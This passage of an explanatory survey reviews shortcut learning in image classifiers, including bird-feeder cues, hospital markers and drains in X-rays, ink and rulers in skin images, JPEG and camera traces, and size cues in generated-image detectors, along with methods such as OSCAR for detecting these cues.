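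Both reviews leave out cases where a network reached the correct answer by relying on a cue such as a feeder. Their results are also a poor guide to performance on images from outside ImageNet. Nearly every validation image labeled "hummingbird" contains a hummingbird, whereas a camera pointed at a garden feeder would produce thousands of pictures of the feeder alone.

### When context is useful evidence

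People use surroundings to recognise things, and it is reasonable for a classifier to do the same. Neuhaus and colleagues accept this, as do Peychev and colleagues, who regard correlated features as harmless until they lead to a wrong prediction. The panel in Vasudevan and colleagues' study also relied on context when it reviewed a yellow car that ViT-3B had labelled "taxi", though nothing but its colour marked it as one. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis, found the same car model and licence plate design, and accepted the label.

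Probability theory can help determine how much weight a cue deserves. Suppose a blurred shape is equally likely to be a hummingbird or a moth, and that feeders appear in 15 per cent of hummingbird pictures and 1 per cent of moth pictures (the second figure is invented). Seeing a feeder then raises the probability of a hummingbird from 50 to 94 per cent, since 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.01) ≈ 0.94. But suppose the animal is in focus and its shape alone makes a bee 1,000 times as likely as a hummingbird, with feeders as rare in bee pictures as in moth pictures. The feeder multiplies the odds of a hummingbird by 15, which raises them to only 15 to 1,000, so a classifier that combined the evidence properly would answer "bee". Networks make errors even by this standard, which allows the use of context. In Neuhaus and colleagues' examples, four networks answered "hummingbird" for photographs of bees on a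 feeder, although "bee" is one of ImageNet's classes. Similarly, many pictures of fountains were classified as "fireboat", because jets of water are more common in the fireboat images.

An empty feeder is a less clear case, because none of the 1,000 labels fits it and "hummingbird" may well be the best guess available. This weakens the evidence from the example photographs, which show only the label that a network assigned. It weakens the AUC results less, because the test does not require a network to assign another label. The network only has to give an actual hummingbird a higher "hummingbird" score than a feeder, and even strong networks often fail the equivalent test for flagpoles and pucks.

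The objection also affects how to interpret a drop in test accuracy after a correction. If a test image is labelled "puck" but shows only players and ice, a network that stops relying on the players will get it wrong, even though it is no worse at recognising pucks. However, a photo-search service whose users upload the same sort of pictures as ImageNet's would become less accurate if it stopped using such cues. The 15 per cent in the example above holds only for data collected in the same way. At the garden camera, every picture contains a feeder, so the feeder gives no information about whether a bird is there.

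### The same cues in multimodal language models

Multimodal language models answer questions about an image in words, so they can reply that there is no bird. This makes them a useful check on whether the feeder error comes only from a fixed list of labels. *SpurLens* (2025) describes an automatic search for the cues that most affect such models. For LLaVA, one of the models tested, the strongest cue for "bird" was again a feeder, and a picture of an empty feeder could lead the model to report a bird.

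The study measured how often models report an object that is not in the picture. Averaged over classes, every model in the study made this error at least 5 times as often when strong cues were present on COCO, a dataset with 80 kinds of everyday object, and at least 18 times as often on ImageNet. The ratios do not show how common the error is, since a rise from 0.1 to 1.8 per cent would also be eighteenfold. They were also measured on the cues that the search had picked out as the most harmful, and newer models may do better. Even so, these models could answer "no" and evidently still treated a feeder as evidence of a bird that was not there.

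## Hospital marks, drains and rulers in medical images

Medical images acquire cues to disease from where and when hospitals examine patients. Staff bring a portable X-ray machine to patients who are too ill to leave the ward, so traces of that machine in an image become associated with severe disease. Hospitals that treat sicker patients also have their own scanners, markers and ways of storing images, which can become cues too. Doctors often order another X-ray after treatment has started, and that image shows the treatment alongside the disease.

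### Pneumonia and the hospital that took the X-ray

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a model trained at one hospital works at another. It used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of Indiana hospitals. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2 per cent at Mount Sinai, 1.2 per cent at the NIH and 1.0 per cent in Indiana. The difference arose partly because most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines on the wards, and partly because the program that labelled them from radiologists' reports counted a disease as present even if the report mentioned it only as a possibility.

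The table gives the AUC of three networks, here for scoring X-rays with pneumonia above those without it. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals' images scored 0.931 on their combined test images, but within each hospital it did about as well as the network trained only on that hospital's images. Its high score must therefore come largely from comparisons between a Mount Sinai X-ray and an NIH one, where identifying the hospital helps greatly.

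Zech and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.861 on the test images for a rule that ignores the picture and answers "yes" to pneumonia for every Mount Sinai image. The AUC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of the share of pneumonia images it marks "yes" and the share of other images it marks "no". About 91 per cent of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80 per cent of the others came from the NIH, so this rule's AUC should be about (0.91 + 0.80) / 2, or 0.86.

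The jointly trained network's AUC fell to 0.815 on Indiana's images. This was still the highest of the three networks, so combining the hospitals' data did not make the network worse at detecting pneumonia in Indiana. But the AUC of 0.931 would have led a doctor there to trust the network too much.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9 per cent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Heatmaps showed that it relied heavily on the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to indicate left or right. These markers look different at different hospitals. Covering them would not have hidden the hospital, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95 per cent certainty.

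In the later paper *Automated Method for Evaluating Neural Network's Attention Focus*, Szandała and Maciejewski (2021) write that a network learned to read a metal "L" as a sign of disease because technicians place it directly on the body only when a patient is too weak to stand. For this, they cite a paper about a method for making attribution maps. Zech and colleagues, however, link the marker to the hospital and do not mention patients lying down.

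Zech and colleagues tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the network to rely on which hospital an image came from. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5 per cent but varying each hospital's share of the cases. With equal rates at the two hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on test images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With rates of 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals' images and fell to 0.641 on Indiana's. Reversing the imbalance gave AUCs of 0.849 and 0.683, respectively.

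This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut, since the sampling changed the link between hospital and disease but kept the overall disease rate the same. The size of the loss in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and the 95 per cent confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

A network trained and used in a single hospital can still have this problem. At Mount Sinai, a network identified without error whether a portable X-ray came from the wards or the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 per cent) than in the emergency department (32.8 per cent). Zech and colleagues noticed the reversed images only when they looked through the X-rays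 afterwards.

### COVID-19 images from two collections

A more extreme case arose during the COVID-19 pandemic. X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, so several groups of developers took their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this design to see what such networks learn. They combined 408 X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection of images from scientific papers and websites with 112,120 NIH X-rays of patients without COVID-19. For comparison, they built a second dataset in which the positive and negative images all came from the Valencia region of Spain, though from different sets of hospitals and different periods.

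When every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another, any difference between the sources predicts the diagnosis perfectly. A common remedy is to train a network to compute features that do not reveal an image's source. It fails in this case because such features could not reveal the diagnosis either.

DeGrave and colleagues tested each network on new images from its own dataset and then on the other dataset. The AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 for one network and from 0.995 to 0.70 for the other. Since guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, the networks lost about half and three-fifths of their advantage over guessing, respectively. The researchers had expected the Spanish dataset to cause less trouble because its images came from the same region, but the drop still occurred.

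They also tested simpler networks, which had the same gap, so the number of parameters did not explain it. Another possible explanation was that images in scientific papers show clear signs of COVID-19, while many Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test but normal-looking lungs. However, the gap remained when they counted only the Spanish cases in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

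Attribution maps highlighted the lungs in some images. In others, they highlighted the left-right markers, arrows from the published figures, the corners of the picture or the diaphragm. DeGrave and colleagues also trained image-generating networks to make negative X-rays look positive for COVID-19, and vice versa. The networks changed the density of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also added or removed markers and altered the edges of the picture.

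The researchers tested the cue directly by swapping the markers of two X-rays. They measured the change in the log odds of COVID-19, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network assigned to the disease. With the marker from the positive image, the negative X-ray's log odds rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from about one chance in a million to almost one in two. The positive X-ray's log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, still a probability of almost 99 per cent. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and hardly any had as large an effect.

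This shows that the marker influenced the network, though the published figures cover only one pair of images. Something besides the marker evidently contributed to the network's positive classification of the second X-ray, whether the lungs or another cue. Patient position may be one such cue. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tend to be in the positive images, raised the log odds by about 6.5.

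Keeping only the lungs in an X-ray would remove the markers and the shoulders. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* (2021), Bassi and Attux describe a system that separates the lungs before classifying them. Its heatmaps agreed with areas that radiologists consider important, but they still found evidence of bias from the choice of databases. This fits Zech and colleagues' finding that a classifier can identify the hospital from most parts of an X-ray.

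Developers can also look for such cues before they train a diagnostic network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) uses "detective" networks that each respond to one kind of cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate the positive images from the negative ones, the dataset contains that cue. The method found differences in both sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely shared dataset assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. It can't rule out cues for which no one has built a detective.

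### Drains and collapsed lungs

In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung collapses. Doctors often insert a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Zech and colleagues pointed out that many of the NIH's X-rays labelled pneumothorax show such a tube, which is easier to see than the collapsed lung. A network might therefore learn to detect the tube and miss emergency patients who do not have one yet.

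Zech and colleagues warned of this but did not test it. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, cite two later studies, from 2020 and 2023, as evidence that drains lead networks to learn shortcuts.

An average can completely hide this failure. In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 X-rays with a pneumothorax show a drain, as do 90 of 9,000 X-rays without a pneumothorax. A network that detects only drains finds 80 per cent of the cases and raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of the other patients, which gives an AUC of about 0.9. Untreated patients have no drain, so the network gives them all the same score and its AUC among them is 0.5. An early warning would be most useful for these patients.

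Testing at another hospital may not reveal this shortcut, because doctors elsewhere also treat collapsed lungs with drains. A more suitable test is to compare the network's accuracy on pneumothorax images with and without a drain. In the example, the network would detect all 800 cases with a drain and none of the other 200. Whether a drain is visible is not part of the diagnosis, so someone has to check the images and label them.

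### Rulers and ink beside skin lesions

In skin images, doctors may add the cue themselves. A dermatologist worried about a mole may draw on the skin around it before surgery, or lay a ruler beside it to record its size. If dermatologists do this mostly for suspicious moles, ink and rulers become associated with melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A network that uses these cues is then partly repeating the doctor's earlier judgement.

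Winkler, Fink and colleagues studied surgical ink markings in 2019, using a network that recognises melanoma in magnified skin images. Achara and colleagues cite this study as a demonstration of shortcut learning in medicine. Rulers could mislead a network in the same way.

Masking is a better test here than it was for ImageNet's cartons, where the watermark lay on top of the box. A ruler normally lies beside the mole, so cropping can remove the ruler and leave the mole intact. Ink can run close to the edge of a mole, so cropping it out may also remove part of the mole. Researchers can instead photograph the same harmless mole before and after someone marks the skin. If the lighting and camera position stay the same and the network's melanoma score rises, the ink must be responsible.

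A classifier that relies on ink marks or rulers could give a marked but harmless mole a high melanoma score, which could lead to unnecessary surgery. It could also give a low score to a melanoma photographed at home without them, which could delay treatment. Adding the marks to test images of harmless moles would reveal the first error, and removing them from images of melanomas would reveal the second.

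### OSCAR: comparing a disease network with a network that predicts the cue

Ink, drains and metal markers are visible once someone knows to look for them, but other cues are not. For example, networks can predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray or brain scan, although doctors generally cannot point to the features that reveal it in a brain scan. OSCAR, a method Achara and colleagues published in December 2025, tests whether a network relies on such a cue by comparing attribution maps from several networks.

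In one chest X-ray experiment, the suspected cue was the patient's sex, which researchers deliberately made predictive of pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Of 10,000 training images, 4,975 showed women with an effusion and 4,975 showed men without one. Only 25 showed men with an effusion, and 25 showed women without one.

OSCAR requires three networks. The first is the network under test, which here learned to detect effusions from the skewed images. The second is a baseline that learned the same task from 2,500 images of each combination of sex and diagnosis. The third learned to predict sex from those balanced images.

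Each network then produces an attribution map for every test image. OSCAR divides the maps into regions, such as the squares of a grid, and ranks each map's regions by their average attribution. The median rank of each region across the test images gives one list per network: R_T for the network under test, R_B for the baseline and R_S for the network that predicts sex.

All three networks may rank the middle of the chest highly, so a simple comparison of R_T with R_S could be misleading. OSCAR therefore uses linear regression to predict R_T from R_B and keeps the errors of that prediction, e_T. It does the same for R_S to get e_S. The result is the partial correlation

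ρ = Corr(e_T, e_S).

A high correlation means that the tested network tends to depart from the baseline in the same direction as the network that predicts sex. For example, a region below the lungs raises the correlation if the baseline gives it little importance but the other two networks both rank it near the top. Each region's contribution is the product of its two standardized errors, and a map of these contributions shows which regions account for the result.

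On the chest X-rays, ρ was 0.90 to 0.92 for a ResNet-50 and 0.76 to 0.80 for InceptionV3, another convolutional network. On brain scans, where the researchers had made sex predictive of Alzheimer's disease, it was 0.89. As they raised the share of X-rays that broke the link between sex and effusion in steps from 0.5 to 40 per cent, the correlation fell towards zero and worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the combination of sex and diagnosis where the network does worst) increased. OSCAR's result therefore followed the strength of a shortcut that the researchers had created.

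The cue was hard to remove even after it had been located. Achara and colleagues used the maps to weaken the influence of suspect regions and strengthen that of task-related ones, without retraining. In a comparison task with photographs of faces, where gender predicted hair colour, this raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 20.8 to 74.8 per cent. On chest X-rays, the ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy rose only from 25.9 to 30.3 per cent, and InceptionV3's fell slightly. The results may differ because hair and facial features occupy separate parts of a photograph, whereas fluid can appear in different places in the chest and the signs of sex may be spread over the same area, partly as shadows from breast tissue.

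OSCAR requires the sex of every training patient and enough balanced data to train a baseline, but a developer who has both could simply use the baseline. Achara and colleagues answer that balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, and that OSCAR can help a developer decide whether this is necessary. The regions also have to correspond from image to image. A drain or ruler that appears in a different place each time could disappear from the median ranks, so the results for sex may not carry over to such objects.

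### Cues that belong to the patient

A metal marker can be cropped out of an X-ray, but age and sex affect much of the body. Networks that predicted sex from chest X-rays were right 92.4 per cent of the time with one architecture and 88.6 per cent with another. Removing all information about age and sex would probably also remove some information about disease.

It may not be necessary to remove information about sex from a network's features. Achara and colleagues tested how well a simple classifier could recover sex from the internal features of their effusion networks. For ResNet-50, the AUC was 0.924 with the skewed training data and 0.909 with the balanced data. The network trained on balanced data had much higher worst-group accuracy, even though its features contained almost as much information about sex. Such information is thus poor evidence that a network's diagnoses depend on sex.

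Age is harder to judge as a shortcut because it can be medically relevant. In an article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave gives the example of a system that recognises that a patient is elderly and infers a higher chance of COVID-19 because the disease is more common in older people. He calls this shortcut "not wrong per se", but objects that a doctor would expect the result to reflect signs of disease in the image.

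The doctor also knows the patient's age and may count it twice. Suppose, hypothetically, that being elderly multiplies the odds of a disease by 4 and the appearance of the lungs multiplies them by 2. Together they should multiply the odds by 8. If the network's result already includes both factors and the doctor adjusts for age again, the odds are multiplied by 32. A developer could avoid this by stating that the result takes age into account, or by balancing the training data so that age no longer predicts the label.

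### What a second hospital can and cannot reveal

Testing at another site exposed the hospital cue in pneumonia detection and the source cue in COVID-19 detection, but it can miss cues that are present at both sites. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from the front or the back, in images from hospitals not used in training. The differences in patient position between positive and negative images also appeared in both of their datasets. They conclude that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance. This is plausible, but the results for sex show only that a network could use sex as a cue, and the researchers did not measure how much each cue contributed to the remaining accuracy.

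Performance can also drop at a second site for reasons other than a shortcut. *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.95 to 0.99 for a network that detects eye diseases, but only 64.7 per cent accuracy on 68 patients at a clinic. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because AUC and accuracy are different measures. One cause was that images of the same patient appeared in both the training and test sets. When the researchers kept each patient's images in a single set, the average AUC fell from 0.976 to 0.934, and a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms fell from 0.931 to 0.623. The clinic also had a larger share of healthy patients, 51 per cent against 21.

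Some recent networks lose little accuracy on images from other sources. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) reviews six studies published since 2022. A network that distinguishes COVID-19 from influenza on chest scans had an AUC of 0.91 on images from its own source and 0.90 on images from other sources. In a study of multiple sclerosis, the AUC on outside images was 0.933 when the training data included generated images and 0.836 when it did not. Six studies are too few to establish a trend, and they cover different diseases and kinds of scan.

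One of the six tested a commercial product for detecting prostate cancer that carries the CE mark, which medical devices need for sale in the European Union. Its AUC was 0.95 on internal images and 0.91 on external ones. It found 96 per cent of the significant cancers in the internal images and 95 per cent in the external ones, and correctly cleared 68 and 67 per cent of the other patients. The similar results suggest that the product copes with a change of site, but it could still rely on a cue that both sets of images share.

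There is less evidence about actual use of the COVID-19 networks. According to the Allen School article, several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, one of the systems whose training design DeGrave and colleagues reproduced, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use of such systems was rare or nonexistent, because hospitals normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test and were wary of liability.

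## Compression and camera traces that people cannot see

A network can detect the settings a website used to save a photograph and may use them to predict what the photograph shows. Unlike a hospital marker or a bird feeder, the traces of these settings are usually invisible to people, even those who know to look for them.

Most photographs on the web are JPEG files, which save space by discarding detail. JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually rounding the finest patterns most coarsely. A quality setting controls how coarse the rounding is. Another setting, chroma subsampling, controls whether the file keeps the colour of every pixel or one colour value for every four. At high quality, people rarely notice any loss, but the rounding leaves regularities in the pixel values.

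Websites differ in their settings and also in their subjects. Suppose that most bird photographs in a dataset come from a photo-sharing site that saves at quality 95, and most pictures of kettles come from shops that save at 75. The quality setting then predicts the label. Stojnić and colleagues measured how strong such links are in ImageNet with Cramér's V:

V = √(χ² / (n(k − 1)))

Here χ² measures how far the number of images with each combination of class and setting departs from what we would expect if the two were unrelated, n is the number of images, and k is the number of classes or of settings, whichever is smaller. V runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.047 for the 1,000-class ImageNet and 0.067 for the full set of about 21,000 classes. These associations are weak, and part of each is probably due to chance. With so many classes, V would be about 0.03 and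 0.04, respectively, even if labels and settings were unrelated, and Stojnić and colleagues do not mention correcting for this.

### Reading the settings from an encoder's output

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) had already looked for such traces in 47 vision encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers for other models to use. The encoders included CLIP, DINOv2 and several networks trained on ImageNet's labels. The researchers recompressed ImageNet's pictures with six combinations of settings (quality 75, 85 or 95, with full or reduced colour). They left the encoders unchanged and trained a linear classifier to identify the combination from each encoder's numbers. Accuracy exceeded 80 per cent for the best encoders trained on captioned images, compared with 17 per cent for guessing, and it was equally high for identifying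 degrees of sharpening and resizing. Encoders trained without labels or captions generally did worst.

Nobody can change the camera after taking a picture, so the group collected 356,459 Flickr photographs whose files record the camera and its settings. Photographers may choose certain cameras for certain subjects, which would let a classifier infer the camera from the subject. To limit this, the group blanked out the central 95 per cent of each picture, which left too little to recognise objects, and never used the same photographer's pictures for both training and testing. Guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11 per cent of the time. From the remaining border, every caption-trained model identified the correct manufacturer more than 20 per cent of the time, and some did so more than 30 per cent of the time.

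### Changing only the compression

An encoder's numbers can contain a trace that doesn't affect predictions, as with patients' sex in chest X-rays, so Ramos and colleagues tested whether compression could change the predicted object. They classified each test picture by a vote among the training pictures whose numbers were closest to its own. For a test picture of a cow saved at quality 75, one version of the experiment saved the training pictures of cows at 75 and those of other objects at 95. The other version swapped the two training qualities. The photographs were otherwise the same, so any difference in accuracy between the versions must come from the compression.

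Accuracy was higher when the cow pictures shared the test picture's setting and lower when pictures of the other classes did. The effect was largest in caption-trained models and in some versions of ConvNeXt trained on labels. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Stojnić and colleagues later measured a gap of 2.7 percentage points between the two arrangements. Both arrangements are extreme, because setting them up requires knowing the right answer. When Ramos and colleagues assigned the settings at random, accuracy was typically only slightly lower than with identical settings. Compression therefore has little effect in a well-mixed collection, but it could matter more where pictures of one class come mostly from one website.

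To test for camera traces, the group photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one picture of a pair as the query, an encoder had to rank the other above pictures of different things. Every encoder did worse when the pictures of different things came from the same type of camera as the query. One fell from nearly perfect to below 85 per cent. The cause may be visible, since a phone from 2020 and a compact camera from 2008 can differ in colour, noise and sharpness.

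### Where the sensitivity comes from

Ramos and colleagues could not establish why encoders pick up these traces. Stojnić and colleagues propose that encoders learn to do so because settings and labels are linked in the training data. Their main evidence is the experiment in which they assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings and varied the share of images that followed this rule. As the share rose, ResNet-50 became better at identifying JPEG settings, and changes in compression disrupted its object predictions more. It also became better at identifying the amount of resizing, the camera's manufacturer and the lens aperture, none of which the researchers had linked to the classes. The network apparently learned to attend to fine pixel detail in general. Two vision transformers showed the same pattern, as did a ResNet-50 trained on images resized by class instead of recompressed.

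The group also examined LAION, where about 40 million images carry camera data. It sorted their captions into 6,238 topics and found, for example, that football pictures tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. It then drew three training sets of 6.4 million images with weaker, natural and stronger links between topic and camera data (V of 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396). CLIP-style networks trained on the set with the strongest links were the most easily misled by camera type.

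These experiments show that strong links increase the sensitivity. It is less clear whether the weak links in the original ImageNet account for the sensitivity of ordinary models. When the group assigned JPEG settings at random, the network could barely identify them, and was less accurate than a network trained on the original files. But random recompression also exposes a network to varied settings within every class, which may itself train it to ignore them.

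Stojnić and colleagues also found that a network trained on Stable Diffusion images, all saved with the same settings, was about as sensitive to changes in those settings as one trained on ImageNet. They suggest that the image generator had reproduced traces from its own training data. A simpler possibility is that training on images with identical settings does nothing to make a network less sensitive to changes in them.

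### Reducing the sensitivity

The group tried two remedies. The first randomly changes the colours of training images, blurs some and turns others grey, which disturbs fine traces but leaves the objects recognisable. The second adds a linear layer to the output of a trained encoder. A classifier learns to predict the JPEG setting from the layer's output, and the layer then learns to make that prediction as uncertain as possible while keeping its output close to the encoder's. These two steps alternate ten times. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The last three columns give the gap in accuracy between favourable and unfavourable comparison pictures.

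| Remedy | JPEG setting named correctly (%) | Objects classified correctly (%) | Gap from JPEG (points) | Gap from resizing (points) | Gap from camera type (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 37.3 | 78.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Altered training images | 30.7 | 77.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Added layer | 31.2 | 77.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 24.7 | 76.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The added layer learned only from JPEG settings but also reduced the effects of resizing and camera type. This is encouraging because, with visible cues, correcting one shortcut can strengthen another. However, the layer lowered accuracy on ordinary images by up to 1.7 points.

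Altering the training images also raised accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, from 26.4 to 30.0 per cent. Stojnić and colleagues attribute such gains to weaker reliance on compression and camera traces, though training on grey pictures could also help directly with drawings.

### Naming the dataset

In 2011 Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained a classifier to identify which of twelve datasets an image came from, and it did far better than guessing. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the experiment with three much larger web collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. A network trained on them identified the correct collection for 84.7 per cent of new images, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning averaged 45.4 per cent, although they could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked. When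 Liu and He split a single collection into three at random, networks did no better than guessing on new images.

Liu and He doubted that compression was the main explanation. Their networks still reached 78.1 per cent accuracy when trained and tested on heavily blurred pictures, and 68.4 per cent on pictures reduced to 32 by 32 pixels.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, object that such damage may leave traces of a picture's original size intact. Software resizes every picture before a network processes it, and the result depends on how much it shrinks or enlarges the picture. The three collections differ markedly in their typical sizes. They generated 1,000 meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, and three networks each assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. With textures of 640 by 640 pixels, a common size in CC, the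 most frequent answer was CC.

This is good evidence that the networks use image size, but not good evidence that they use little else. Shrinking all pictures to 112 pixels and then enlarging them lowered accuracy from about 85 to about 70 per cent, still twice the rate for guessing, and some of the loss may come from the missing detail. Saleknia and Sabokrou also sorted the images into three groups by their DINOv2 features, without using the dataset names. The groups matched the datasets for only 47 per cent of images, from which Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the collections barely differ in content. But this method groups pictures by their largest differences, perhaps people versus products, and two collections can contain both in quite different proportions without forming separate groups. Liu and He's volunteers noticed such differences, including more products on white backgrounds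 in DataComp.

### File formats in detectors of generated images

Recognising an image's source does harm when the source also predicts the label, as it did when developers took X-rays with and without COVID-19 from different collections. Datasets for detecting AI-generated images often have the same problem. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) examined one of them, GenImage, in *Fake or JPEG?*. GenImage combines photographs from ImageNet with the output of eight image generators. The photographs are JPEG files, while the generated images are PNG files, a format that discards no image data. The paper lists five other datasets with much the same split.

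Detectors trained on GenImage tended to classify generated images as natural after JPEG compression. This could be because the detectors recognise compression, or because compression destroys the marks a generator leaves. To separate these explanations, Grommelt and colleagues used uncompressed photographs of faces, which have no generator marks. One detector classified 80.5 per cent of them as natural. That rose to 94.8 per cent after compression at quality 95 and 100 per cent at quality 60, so the detector was evidently using compression as a cue for "natural".

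Image size was another shortcut. Each generator produces images of one fixed size, while photographs vary in size, and detectors made more mistakes on photographs close in size to the generated images they had trained on.

To remove both cues, the group trained only on images compressed at quality 96 and chose photographs of about the same size as the generated ones. This left 75,000 of roughly 320,000 training images, but ResNet-50's average accuracy across the eight generators' test sets still rose from 71.7 to 82.7 per cent. Compressing training images at random, a common precaution, would not have fully removed the difference, because the photographs would have been compressed twice and the generated images once.

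Later work has changed its tests to account for compression. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* reports separate results for compressed and uncompressed photographs, and *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) uses a test set in which both the real and the generated images are uncompressed.

Sensitivity to fine traces may also be useful. Stojnić and colleagues found that their networks trained on images whose JPEG settings were strongly linked to their class were better at detecting generated images than one trained on the original ImageNet. However, they followed a procedure by Ojha and colleagues, and Grommelt and colleagues list the Ojha dataset among those with JPEG photographs and PNG fakes. Unless Stojnić and colleagues equalised the formats, which they do not mention, some of the improvement could come from recognising the file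 type.

### Confident predictions from a few pixels

Networks can also find evidence for a class in scattered pixels that mean nothing to people. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the smallest set of pixels S that keeps a network confident in its answer:

f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

Here x_S is the image with every pixel outside S masked, f_c is the probability the network gives to class c, and τ is a threshold such as 0.99. The search starts from the whole image and repeatedly masks the pixel whose removal lowers the probability least. For ImageNet's larger images, the group used a faster version that masks many pixels at a time.

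CIFAR-10 contains 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. A ResNet-20 classified 92.5 per cent of whole test images correctly. It did equally well when Carter and colleagues kept only the 5 per cent of pixels that the search had masked last, about 51 per image. With a random 5 per cent, it did no better than guessing. Four people who saw the selected pixels of 100 images classified 19.2 per cent correctly on average. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 network needed on average 9 per cent of an image to be at least 90 per cent confident. Many of these pixels lay near the image borders. In an image of a pizza, they traced the plate and the table, and in one of a traffic light, they were in the sky.

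Carter and colleagues then trained new networks on the selected pixels alone. These networks reached 92.5 per cent accuracy on the selected pixels of CIFAR-10's test images. On ImageNet, accuracy was 71.4 per cent, about six points lower than with whole images. The group concludes that the pixels contain real statistical patterns, which are valid within the benchmark because its training and test images come from the same source.

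The conclusion needs a qualification because the first network chose the pixels after processing the whole image, so their positions may reveal its answer even if their colours carry little information about the object. The new networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 was almost identical to the first network's, as one would expect if the positions did reveal its answer. Randomly placed pixels cannot do this, and networks trained on a random 5 per cent of pixels still scored 50 per cent, five times the rate for guessing. This effect is smaller, but it is cleaner evidence of patterns in the data.

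The experiments also show that a few pixels are enough for a prediction, but they do not show that the network ignores the rest when it has the whole picture. Other trained networks correctly classified only 26 to 29 per cent of the pixel sets selected using one ResNet-18, so different networks rely on different patterns. Averaging several networks therefore increased the number of pixels needed for a confident answer. Blanking out a random fifth of the pixels during training and testing also increased this number. It raised ResNet-20's accuracy on corrupted images from 69.4 to 75.5 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on clean images by 1.5 points.

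### Why inspection misses these cues

A person can look through every cow photo in a dataset without noticing that most were saved with the same JPEG setting. Attribution maps do not solve this problem, because they estimate where the evidence is in an image but not which property of the pixels matters. Compression affects the whole picture, including the cow, so a map that highlights the cow's body would look reassuring whether the network had recognised the cow's shape or the effects of JPEG rounding in 8-by-8 blocks of pixels.

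When a classifier relies on scattered pixels, an accurate map of them would show meaningless dots, which a developer could easily dismiss as a fault in the mapping method. Carter and colleagues warn that methods designed to produce sensible-looking explanations may hide such dots and make a network appear to work as intended. A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on compression traces can test this directly by saving the same pictures at several compression settings and comparing the predictions.

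## Planted cues as a test of detection tools

When nobody suspects a particular cue, developers depend on tools that search for cues, and it is hard to know what these tools miss. For example, relevance maps revealed the copyright notice in the horse photographs, but nobody has a complete list of the cues that classifier used. Researchers therefore plant a cue in a network and check whether a tool, or a person using it, can find the cue.

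### How researchers plant a cue

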